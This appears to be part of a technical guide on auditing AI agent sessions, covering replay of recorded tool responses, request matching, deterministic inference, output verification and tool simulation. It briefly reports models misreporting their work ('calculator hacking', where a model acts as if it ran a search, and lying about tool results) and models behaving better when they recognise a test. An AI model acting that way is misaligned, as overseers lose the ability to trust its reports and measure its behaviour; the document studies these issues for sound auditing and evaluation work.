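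The auditor should check approvals the same way. If the recording shows that a supervisor approved the $120, the auditor should look for the approval in a system that the agent cannot write to. In Zhao's case, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of the confirmation.

The mail provider's log can confirm the recipient and time of the email to the customer, though it may not contain the text. The policy lookup probably left less evidence. The website's access log might show that the agent requested the page, but not what the page said, so the auditor would need the site's version history or a web proof.

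The model provider may have copies of the model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from one set of runs, and each matched their ledger byte for byte. An auditor who wants such copies should request them before the provider deletes them.

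## Feeding recorded responses back to the agent

An auditor who trusts the recording can put a program called a replayer between the agent and its tools, so that the agent receives the responses from the original session. The replayer must match each new request to a recorded response, which is difficult because a model may word the same request differently each time.

### The replay loop

The replayer sits where the recorder sat, either in hooks inside the scaffold or in a proxy. The auditor restores the session's initial state, blocks the network and starts the scaffold. For each tool call, the replayer then does the following:

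1. It intercepts the request before the tool receives it.
2. It rewrites the request in canonical form, a standard layout that removes trivial differences.
3. It searches the recording for a request that matches under the chosen rule.
4. If it finds one, it returns the stored response, including any stored error, and notes that it has used that response.
5. If it finds none, it logs a miss and does whatever the auditor decided beforehand.

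At the end, the replayer lists the recorded responses it never used. Model calls go through the same loop in full playback and in the recorded part of a prefix replay.

The auditor should block the network separately because the replayer might not do so. NovaFabric, for example, reports network connections during a replay but lets them through, according to Seyedkazemi Ardebili.

The list of unused responses can reveal a change that causes no miss. Suppose the model skips the policy lookup in a re-run and goes straight to a $120 refund. If the matching rule ignores order, every call still matches a recording, and the only sign of the change is the unused policy page. NovaFabric counts a replay as failed if any response goes unused. VCR.py's *Advanced Features* describes a simpler check, a cassette property that indicates whether every response has been played.

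The canonical form needs some care. Here is the refund request from the original session beside one from a re-run:

| Version | Request |
|---|---|
| Original | issue_refund; order: A-1047; amount: 120.00; key: rf-5c19 |
| Re-run | issue_refund; key: rf-e802; amount: 120; order: A-1047 |
| Canonical form of both | issue_refund; amount: 120.00; key: KEY-1; order: A-1047 |

The replayer has sorted the fields, given the amount two decimal places and replaced the random idempotency key with a label. It should number these labels in order of appearance instead of deleting the keys, because a second refund request is a retry if it reuses the first one's key and a separate refund if it doesn't.

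Docker's cagent similarly replaces the identifiers of tool calls, because OpenAI's service generates new random ones on each request, which would otherwise break the replay. Khatchadourian notes that the order of fields may not matter to a tool, whereas a changed account identifier usually does. He warns against discarding fields just to make runs agree more often.

### Four ways to match a request

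A matching rule can cause a false match, where the replayer returns a response that belongs to a different request, or a needless miss, where it rejects a response it should have returned.

| Rule | Typical false match | Typical needless miss |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the session | A different request arrives in the same place | Two independent lookups swap places |
| Exact content | The same request arrives after the data has changed | The model rewords a search |
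| Selected fields | The requests differ only in a field that the rule ignores | The rule includes a field that changes at random |
| Meaning | A small difference in wording matters | The program fails to recognise a paraphrase |

Chawla and Koul's Chronicle matches calls by position, counting separately for each tool, so the third call to a tool gets that tool's third recorded response. The replay fails if the agent calls a tool more or fewer times than it did originally, but Chronicle doesn't detect reordered calls if the counts stay the same. If the agent originally looked up order A-1047 and then A-1052, and the re-run reverses them, each lookup returns the other order's details. Chawla and Koul say that a check on the order of calls would be easy to add, but the version they tested lacks one. Matching by position alone is especially dangerous for payments. If the agent originally refunded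 $120 but tries to refund $80 in the re-run, it receives the recorded message that a refund of $120 went through.

Matching on exact content prevents that error but causes many needless misses. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. The tools were simulations that always gave the same response to the same request, so any variation came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between two runs of a task averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tool names but only 0.69 for the arguments. The arguments differed in search terms, date formats and details such as capitalization ("Alice" and "alice"). The argument score also counts steps where the runs used different tools, so rewording explains only part of why it is lower.

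Yagubyan found no significant link between variation in arguments and success at the task, and calls this variation benign. That may be true of a contact search, but changing a refund from $80 to $120 is also variation in arguments. The replayer therefore needs a separate rule for each tool, so that it can ignore capitalization in a name search but never a difference in the amount of a refund.

Replay software can match a request to a recording by comparing only selected fields, but the auditor needs to check which fields it compares. According to VCR.py's *Configuration*, VCR.py compares a request's method and web address by default, but not its body. A refund request normally carries the amount in the body, so a request for $80 would match a recorded request for $120 unless the user adds the body to the compared fields. Playwright, a browser-testing tool, is stricter by default. According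 to its *Mock APIs* documentation, the address and method must match, and so must the body of a POST request, which sends data to a service. If several recordings match, Playwright picks the one with the most matching headers.

*Server replay with POST*, a question on the forum for the recording proxy mitmproxy, illustrates both errors. The user had recorded several POST requests to one address, each with a different body and response. When mitmproxy compared the bodies, it found no match for the requests. When it ignored the bodies, it returned the first response in the file to every request. The solution in such a case is to find which part of the body changes between runs and put only that part into canonical form.

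A replayer can also match by meaning, using a second model or a similarity score to decide whether two requests mean the same thing. It might correctly match "maximum refund for headphones" to "headphones refund limit", but it might also match "refund limit 2025" to "refund limit 2026". Even when two phrases have the same meaning, a search engine may rank pages differently for them, so the recorded results may differ from what the new request would have returned. Matching by meaning is reasonable for searches if the replayer logs both wordings, but it is a poor choice for requests that pay, send or delete something.

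Luan and colleagues' SymTrace combines two of these rules by requiring each request to match the next recorded request in both canonical content and position. If either differs, SymTrace stops and reports the first difference, without searching later in the recording for a match. This makes a false match unlikely, but it can cause a needless miss when an agent makes calls in parallel. SymTrace lets the framework schedule its own calls, so if the order lookup and the policy lookup swap places, the replay stops even though neither depends on the other. A less strict replayer could use the dependency graph in the replay bundle to allow such swaps.

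### The same request before and after a change

The same request may need a different response later in the session. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads a file, applies a patch and reads the file again. The second read should return the patched text. A replayer that matches requests only by tool name and arguments may return the old text, and the model may conclude that the patch failed.

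Suppose the agent in the refund session looks up order A-1047 before and after the refund. The database returns "paid" the first time and "refunded $120" the second. If the replayer returns "paid" both times, the model may request another refund, and the auditor may blame the model for a mistake the replayer caused.

Web-testing tools handle repeated requests differently. By default, Ruby's VCR plays each response only once because, according to its *Playback repeats*, a real server may respond differently to identical requests in sequence. VCR.py's changelog indicates that, when the user allows repeats, a repeated request gets the first recorded response, which here would be "paid". Mozilla customised mitmproxy to reverse the order of responses so that its tests could show a page in its latest state, such as after a login. With that setting, the refund agent would see the order as already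 refunded before it had done anything.

Playing each response once, in order, works only if the re-run makes the same number of lookups. If the model checks the order twice before issuing the refund, the second check returns "refunded $120" too early. TVCACHE avoids this by comparing the agent's history as well as its current request. It reuses a result only if all the earlier tool calls were the same too. If developers have marked the tools that only read data, it can leave those out of the comparison. The replayer then looks up each response under a key such as:

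kⱼ = (c(xⱼ), c(w₁), …, c(wₘ))

Here xⱼ is the current request, w₁ to wₘ are the earlier calls that changed something, and c puts each one into canonical form. Every lookup before the refund has the same key and returns "paid". After the refund, the key includes the refund request, so the lookup returns "refunded $120".

Vijaya Kumar and colleagues designed this method to speed up the training of agents in sandboxes, where only the agent's own calls change anything. In the refund session, customers and other staff make changes too. If the agent checks its inbox twice and finds the customer's reply only the second time, nothing in its own calls accounts for the difference. For tools like the inbox, the replayer has to rely on the recorded order.

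### The odds of a long session without a miss

A few misses are enough to spoil a long re-run. If each call independently has a probability p of finding a match, the probability that a session of n calls finishes without a miss is pⁿ.

| Calls in the session | p = 0.98 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 87% | 93% | 99% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 2% | 13% | 82% |

With a match rate of 98%, only about one 200-call session in fifty would finish. This calculation applies mainly to recorded-response re-runs, in which the model writes its requests afresh. In full playback, the model's outputs come from the recording, so a miss usually means that the scaffold has changed or that it uses something nobody recorded, such as the time.

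Real calls are not independent, partly because some sessions are easier to repeat than others. Suppose that every call matches in half of the sessions, while each call in the other half matches with probability 0.96. The average is still 0.98, but 56% of 50-call sessions now finish, compared with 36% if every call had a 0.98 chance of matching. For 200-call sessions, the figure rises from 2% to 50%. Argument similarity varied widely between tasks in Yagubyan's study, averaging 0.72 for clearly specified tasks and 0.52 for deliberately vague ones, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings.

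The chance of a match also depends on the model and the step. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching documents. Llama 3.1 70B's runs first diverged at the second step on about half the questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. In Yagubyan's study, 60% of first divergences came within the first two steps. But even the hard tasks in that study averaged only about three tool calls, so most opportunities to diverge came early.

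Finally, one difference can lead to others, because a model that receives an unfamiliar response is more likely to make an unfamiliar request. An auditor planning a long re-run should therefore measure the match rate at each step over several trial runs, rather than estimate a single value of p.

### What to do at a miss

Khatchadourian's advice to set a rule for misses in advance leaves the auditor with four main choices.

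| Choice | What the agent receives | What the re-run can support afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing more | Findings up to and including the unmatched request |
| Return an error | A failure that never happened in the session | Findings about how the agent handles failures |
| Simulate | An invented response | Findings that depend on how realistic the response is |
| Call the live service | Today's response | Findings about a mixture of old and new data |

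Stopping the re-run when it departs from the recording is the safest default for an audit. NovaFabric does this and records where the departure occurred. The stop has to come from outside the scaffold, because many scaffolds catch errors from tools and pass the error text to the model. VCR.py's "none" mode, for instance, raises an error inside the program, so the session may carry on as if the service had failed.

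Unmatched requests are often the most useful result of a re-run. Suppose the auditor re-runs the refund session 50 times, stopping each run at the first unmatched request. The model requests $120 in 31 runs, which finish, and $80 in 15, which stop because $80 has no match. The other four stop earlier, at a reworded lookup. The model therefore requested $120 in 31 of the 46 runs that reached the decision, or 67%. Counting only finished runs would give 100%, because the replayer stopped every run in which the model requested a different amount.

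Returning an error for an unrecorded request keeps the session going but adds an event that the original session did not contain. Mozilla's customised mitmproxy does this, responding with a 404 ("not found") instead of cutting the connection. This matters little when a web page is missing an image. But an agent that gets a 404 for the refund policy may conclude that the company has no policy, and whatever it does next is a reaction to the replayer's error.

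A simulator invents a plausible response, which lets the agent continue without such an obvious fault. The agent's later steps can suggest what it might have done, but they are no longer evidence from recorded responses.

A live call during replay returns a real response, but one from the time of the replay rather than the time of the recording. *ToolCaching* (2026) notes that the result of an encyclopedia query may remain valid for weeks, while financial data may expire in seconds. A live call can also repeat a payment, so the replayer should distinguish tools that read from tools that write. NovaFabric requires the operator to permit each class of live call separately, from reading data to causing effects outside the system. It treats every call made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, as having unknown effects. Its permissive mode, which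 continues after a miss, still enforces these limits on tools, but it sends model calls of unsupported kinds to the real provider.

If the tool works on files or a database that the auditor can copy, running unmatched calls on a restored copy is better than sending them to the live service. TVCACHE restores a saved copy of the sandbox from the last point where the histories agree, then runs only the unmatched calls there. The response is new, but it comes from the right state of the data. In every case, the replayer should label each response as recorded, simulated or live, and mark every step after a miss.

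### How often SymTrace reproduced a failure

Luan and colleagues tested strict replay on failed sessions. They ran 200 web tasks from two existing benchmarks once in each of three frameworks for teams of agents (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One). Of the 600 sessions, 536 failed. Three people independently marked the earliest step at which each failure could have been corrected, and a fourth reviewed their work and made the final choice.

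The researchers then ran three prefix replays of each failed session, each of which went live at the marked step, and compared the results with three full reruns from the original task. All runs requested the same model at temperature zero. A second model judged whether each new session failed in the same way as the original.

| Result | Full rerun | SymTrace replay |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure, average over all attempts | 67.97% | 80.78% |
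| Same failure in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

All 1,608 replays reached the marked step, and hashes of the 6,159 reused steps matched the originals. The three frameworks therefore rebuilt the same requests when they received the same responses. This result is compatible with the poor odds for long sessions, because SymTrace also replayed the model's outputs and the average reused prefix was fewer than four steps long.

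About 19% of the replays did not reproduce the original failure even with an exact prefix, mainly because the marked step and everything after it ran live. In one AG2 session, three replays with identical prefixes produced three different unsupported answers, with no tool calls between the prefix and the answer. In another session, Wikipedia had originally answered a request with status 200 (success), but on replay it returned 429 (too many requests). Such a replay may fail in the same broad way as the original but for a different reason, and the researchers did not count it as a reproduction.

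Missing side effects may also have contributed. In 70 of the 200 tasks, the agent had to change something on a website, and replaying the recorded steps does not repeat such changes. Luan and colleagues kept these sessions in the results and say that SymTrace's guarantees do not cover variation from this cause.

Errors by the judging model account for a smaller part of the gap. In a check of 72 of its judgments, 64 were right, five were wrong and three were uncertain. In all five errors, the model had marked a genuine reproduction as a different failure. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated an error rate of 3.3%, or about 7% if all the uncertain judgments were also wrong.

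Short prefixes limited the advantage over full reruns. In 381 of the 536 sessions, the marked step came so early that SymTrace could reuse only two or three steps. The gain was larger when it could reuse more:

| Steps reused | Gain per attempt | Gain for all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 9.80 points | 6.82 points |
| 4–8 | 17.76 points | 18.69 points |
| 9 or more | 25.69 points | 27.08 points |

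Fixing more of the history may make a failure more likely to recur, which would explain this pattern. But the researchers did not vary the prefix length within a session, and sessions that fail late may differ in other ways from those that fail early. An auditor could test this explanation by replaying one session several times from each of several steps and comparing how often the failure recurs.

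## Repeating the model's own outputs

In SymTrace's tests, replays with identical prefixes sometimes ended in different answers, although every run used temperature zero. An auditor who wants to know whether the model would request $120 again therefore has to allow for variation in the model's own outputs.

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. At temperature zero, the server selects the token with the highest score, but the same prompt can still produce different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which an open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first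 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

### How rounding changes the text

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might score the token "120" by adding 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −90. The exact sum is 10.8, and the score for "80" is 10.2.

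| Requests processed together | Order of addition | Score for "120" | Token selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (100 + 0.4) + (0.4 − 90) = 100 − 89.6 | 10.4 | "120" |
| 4 | ((100 + 0.4) + 0.4) − 90 = 100 − 90 | 10.0 | "80" |

In both rows, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100. In the second row the other 0.4 disappears in the same way, and "80" wins.

The number of requests matters because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) explains the effect with a similar sum. With one request, the GPU splits the sum between two processors to keep both busy, then adds the two partial results. With four requests, each processor adds up its own requests from start to finish. Customers cannot see or control how many other requests arrive at the same moment.

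Real differences are much smaller, partly because GPUs usually carry extra digits during a sum (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*). They matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

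Batching is the main cause of varying outputs, but not the only one. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a model on one request at a time and still got different texts. At step 280, one logit had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the ranking of two tokens. The variation stopped when they switched off one routine in the GPU's standard library.

Each selected token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token can change everything after it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 350 requests run alone with answers to the same requests run on a busy server. Paired answers usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but most diverged almost immediately after the first difference.

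A flip can also change a tool call. In a test by Qi and colleagues, changing the batch altered the requested function call in two of 188 queries. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that varying only the server's load changed 33 of 1,319 answers to maths problems. These rates are low for a single request, but an agent's session may contain dozens of requests.

### Playback, exact re-runs and sampling

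| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Play back the recorded output | The recording | Whether the scaffold handled that output correctly |
| Re-run with a fixed order of operations | The original model, software and hardware setup, with the order already fixed during the session | Whether the recorded prompt leads to the recorded output |
| Sample many times | The original model | How often the model gives each output |

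The exact re-run works only if the operator fixed the order of operations before the session. Fixing it afterwards makes the model's answers repeatable, but they may differ from the original. Exact repetition also hides near-ties, because the model could return $120 every time even if a tiny change in the arithmetic would have produced $80.

Repeated sampling estimates how often the model gives a particular answer, and the auditor should report the uncertainty in that estimate. In the earlier invented re-run, the model requested $120 in 67% of 46 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 79%. If none of 50 runs had produced $120, the true rate could still have been as high as about 6%.

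The runs should use the original temperature. If it was zero, the auditor should also vary the number of other requests on the server. The batch never changes on an idle test server, so 50 identical answers may be little better evidence than one.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that numerical noise noticeably shifts token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but barely moves those close to 0 or 1. They suggest that the probabilities from one run may be enough to estimate the effect of noise, which could spare an auditor repeated runs if the provider returned the probabilities and the recorder kept them. If "120" had a probability of 99.9%, rounding at that step is unlikely to explain the refund, although it may have affected an earlier choice between two almost equally likely tokens. If the probability was 51%, rounding could easily have determined the amount.

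### What deterministic inference costs

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt, s is the random seed, M is the model, D is the hardware and software, T is a set of fixed choices about which GPU routines to use, and B is everything else happening on the server, including other customers' requests. The output is batch-invariant if it stays the same for every possible B. An operator can save everything in the formula except B, so an exact re-run requires batch-invariant output.

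Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting the GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Its batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, has a deterministic mode that builds on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). vLLM, a rival program, has a similar mode.

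Fixed kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to the batch, and they slow down every request in it. When Gond and colleagues added one request that needed determinism to ten that did not, SGLang's output fell to 415 tokens per second, compared with 931 in its normal mode. Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens normally, then uses a fixed-size batch to recompute those of the request that needs determinism, and discards any that differ. It produced 911 tokens per second.

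Later systems reduce the cost in other ways:

| System | How it fixes the order | Cost compared with normal serving |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | Same order at every batch size | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 answers |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, measured by Gond and colleagues | Same order at every batch size | 24–36% fewer tokens per second |
| CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues | Handles each prompt alone, then pads every batch to one size | 32.6 ms per step instead of 19.4 ms |
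| BlockLock, by Qi and colleagues | Keeps the protected request in a batch of fixed shape | 0.5–0.8% more delay |
| Detent, by Xin and colleagues | Keeps fast kernels but fixes which ones run | 4–17% more delay per token |

These figures come from different models, machines and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The slowdown matters more for the original service than for the audit, because an auditor can wait for 50 slow re-runs, but an operator would have to serve every auditable session this way. LLM-42 and BlockLock help here because they let the operator protect only selected requests, such as those from an agent that issues refunds.

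### Where the guarantee stops

Zhao and colleagues do not promise identical results after a change of hardware, kernel version, number format or the number of GPUs that share the model. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on maths problems in 12 setups, with different batch sizes and between one and eight GPUs. With normal kernels, each problem produced 12 different outputs. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average only to about eight. Zhang and colleagues' own kernels, which also fix the order in which results from separate GPUs are added, produced the same output for each problem in all 12 setups, but with 22–63% more delay.

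The built-in modes may also fail on some models. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether logits stayed identical when they changed the batch, split the prompt differently or reused stored calculations. vLLM's mode passed every test on Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma 3 4B, both vLLM's and SGLang's modes failed some tests of every kind, and one vLLM setup matched in only 193 of 296 batch comparisons. A different logit does not always change the selected token, but operators should test the mode on their own model before relying on it. Qin and colleagues' own server, Vosti, has a computer-checked proof and passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

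All these methods require control of the server. An operator that rents a hosted model can use them only if the provider does.

### Checking an output against the stated model

Even without an exact re-run, an auditor can test whether a recorded output plausibly came from the model named in the recording. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this by having a trusted copy of the model score the recorded text instead of generating its own. A mismatch at one token doesn't affect the comparison at later tokens, because the trusted copy always sees the same preceding tokens as the original model did.

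Above temperature zero, many servers choose a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so an auditor with the seed can recreate it. The test, Token-DiFR, then works as follows:

1. The auditor runs the trusted copy once over the recorded prompt and output, which gives the logits at every position.
2. The auditor adds the recreated noise and finds the token t̂ with the highest total.
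3. The auditor compares that total with the total for the recorded token t*:

   δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*])

4. The auditor caps extreme values of δ, averages over many tokens and compares the result with the range from runs known to be correct.

Here ℓ is the logit, T is the temperature and g is the noise. If the tokens agree, δ is zero. Suppose the recorded token is "120" but the trusted copy picks "80", giving "80" a total of 10.4 and "120" a total of 10.3. Then δ is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If the total for "120" were 6.4, δ would be 4, which is much harder to explain by rounding.

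Karvonen and colleagues found that the tokens matched more than 98% of the time when the setup was correct. They then introduced deliberate faults and measured detection as AUC, the chance that a faulty sample scores worse than a correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, the results were:

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
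|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Model compressed to 4-bit numbers | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored calculations compressed to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The correct samples in this test came from several hardware setups, which made small faults harder to detect. When the trusted copy ran on the same hardware and software as the original, a few thousand tokens were enough to reveal even the temperature change.

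In a session with a few hundred tokens of model output, the test could therefore detect a heavily compressed model, but not a slightly wrong temperature. It also can't reliably show that someone edited a single amount, because even in correct output from Llama 3.1 8B, the trusted copy's sampling settings would have ruled out about four tokens in 10,000.

The auditor needs the model's weights, the exact prompt (including any formatting the server adds), the sampling method, and either the seed or a session run at temperature zero. When Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, two scored poorly at least partly because they used an older prompt format. Without the seed, the auditor can measure how probable the recorded tokens were on average, but detecting some faults this way takes five to ten times as many samples, and a dishonest provider can evade this check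 by adjusting the temperature.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs no seed and detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. The server has to save short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations during the session. These fingerprints show only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it, so a dishonest operator could write a false answer, run the model over it and save fingerprints that pass the check.

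### When the model or its reasoning is missing

Only the provider can run DiFR on a hosted model whose weights are secret. If the provider changes or withdraws the model, the auditor can no longer sample it either. A newer model might request $80 in all 50 runs, but that would not show whether the original model's $120 request was typical or a rare accident. Full playback still works, but it tests only the scaffold.

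An operator should therefore run the samples as soon as someone disputes a session, without waiting for the full audit. If the model's weights are public, the operator can keep copies of them and the serving software.

Hidden reasoning causes a similar loss even while the model is available. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some providers return only a summary of it or nothing at all. The recording of the refund session might contain the policy page and the request for $120 but none of the reasoning in between. Sampling still works because each new run produces its own reasoning, but DiFR doesn't, because each visible token's score depends on all the text before it, including the hidden reasoning. The provider could run the DiFR test only if it had kept that reasoning.

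Missing reasoning can also affect prefix replay. If the original model had its earlier reasoning available at step 4 and the replayed model does not, their inputs differ even though the visible messages match. When a provider returns the reasoning as an encrypted block for the scaffold to send back, the recorder should save the block unchanged. The auditor cannot read the block, but a replay may need it while the provider still accepts it.

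## Simulating responses that were never recorded

If the model calls a tool to issue an $80 refund in a re-run and the recording has no response to that call, the auditor can have a simulator make one up instead of stopping the run. The simulator is usually a second language model. It receives the call and any available information about the tool, such as its documentation or earlier calls, and writes a response the tool might have returned.

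### Imitating tools for benchmarks

Researchers developed these simulators mainly for benchmarks, which are standard tests of models. One benchmark, ToolBench, measures how well models use thousands of public web services. By early 2024 its results had drifted. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 44.4% of trial calls to its services still succeeded and that every method the researchers retested scored lower than before. They built a replacement that tries three sources in order:

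1. It looks for the same call in a cache of about 165,000 past responses.
2. If the cache has no match, it calls the real service.
3. If the real service fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response, using the service's documentation and up to five real calls as examples.

This made the benchmark much more stable. Scores barely changed even when the researchers made half the services unavailable. The cache supplied about 97% of the responses for models whose earlier calls had helped fill it, but only 76–91% for newer models. An auditor who re-runs a session with a newer model should therefore expect more cache misses.

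Two features of this design would be dangerous in an audit. The second step could send an unmatched refund request to the real payment service. The system also saves simulated responses in the cache, so a later run may receive one as though it had been recorded. An auditor should keep simulated responses in a separate file.

Guo and colleagues wanted their simulator's answers to be reasonable rather than exact. If a model asks for today's weather, for example, they accept any reasonable temperature. Three people compared real and simulated responses from 70 services and could not reliably tell which were real. But a reasonable answer is not enough for a refund policy, because the simulator could give a limit of $120 when the real page said $80.

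In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, the same group (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tried to get closer to the real responses by training a small model on about 95,000 pairs of requests and responses from more than 7,400 services. They collected real pairs and had GPT-4o generate more from those examples. They compared the model's responses with real ones using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share.

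| Calls tested | MirrorAPI | GPT-4o without this training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful calls to services in the training data | 74–86 | 10–15 |
| Successful calls to new services | 36 | 13 |
| Failed calls to new services | 90 | 11 |

MirrorAPI was good at imitating services it had trained on but much worse at imitating new ones. Failed calls were probably easier to imitate because error messages follow a few patterns. These failures came from faulty requests, such as those missing an argument. MirrorAPI does not imitate connection problems, so it would not reproduce a refund request that timed out.

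### OpenAI's forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method for estimating, before a model is released, how often it will misbehave. The method is a form of prefix replay applied to many conversations. OpenAI takes a real conversation with an older model, keeps everything up to one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. After the release, OpenAI applies the same checks to real conversations to see whether the estimates were right.

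The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. In 13 cases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The forecasts predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, while OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, did so in seven.

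*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the accompanying paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a less favourable comparison, in which the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The team finalised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before any of them had looked at the outcomes.

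Real conversations rarely look like tests, which is an advantage because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and that would make the forecast too low. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and 99–100% of traditional tests.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. Let r(X→Y) be the rate when model X continues conversations from model Y's deployment, and r(X) the rate when X is in real use. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

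r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor is the effect of using conversations from an older model. The second compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, so it isolates the differences between the simulated and real environments. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below. Differences between the environments accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

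Williams and colleagues suspect the error arose mainly because they generated the replies with different software from that behind ChatGPT, which they have since corrected. The 21-fold error shows that a mismatch in the environment can make a behaviour almost disappear, but it doesn't measure how misleading simulated tools are. If the agent never refunds $120 in a re-run, the auditor should check for such a mismatch before concluding that the original refund was a rare accident.

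According to OpenAI, the method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. It depends on private conversations that outside auditors rarely have. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public collection of older chats instead. Their forecasts were usually within about a factor of three of the real rates, but errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents than in the others.

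### Simulating the tools of coding agents

Continuing an agent's session is harder than continuing a chat, because the agent's next steps depend on files and services that have since changed. Restoring all of them is often impractical. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems is risky, because the model could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools.

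Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. They chose sessions for which they still had the complete code. GPT-5.4 had run the original sessions, and GPT-5.5 took over for the final turn, meaning everything the agent does after the user's last message. The simulator had four aids:

| Aid | What the simulator does with it | Equivalent for the refund session |
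|---|---|---|
| The original trajectory | Repeats the recorded result for an identical call and adapts it for a similar one | The recorded policy page, for a reworded search |
| The code as it stood at the time | Runs commands that need no outside service and returns their real output | A copy of the order database from that day |
| A database of calls and responses from other sessions | Checks what the tool's responses usually look like | Responses to earlier $80 refunds |
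| Read-only access to services | Looks up what a network call would probably have returned | The policy website and order records as they are now |

The original trajectory also lets the simulator repeat temporary faults, such as a lost connection. Williams and colleagues consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The trajectory becomes less useful as the new model's actions diverge from it.

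In a test of realism, GPT-5.4 saw the shared beginning of a session and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Each aid seemed to help on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

The result is impressive, but GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, so it may have overlooked faults typical of its own writing. The researchers also used agents to tune the two sets of instructions against each other over eight rounds, and a different judge might have spotted more faults. The aids let the simulator reuse recorded responses and run real commands, so the 49.5% measures the whole system rather than the model's skill at making up a missing response.

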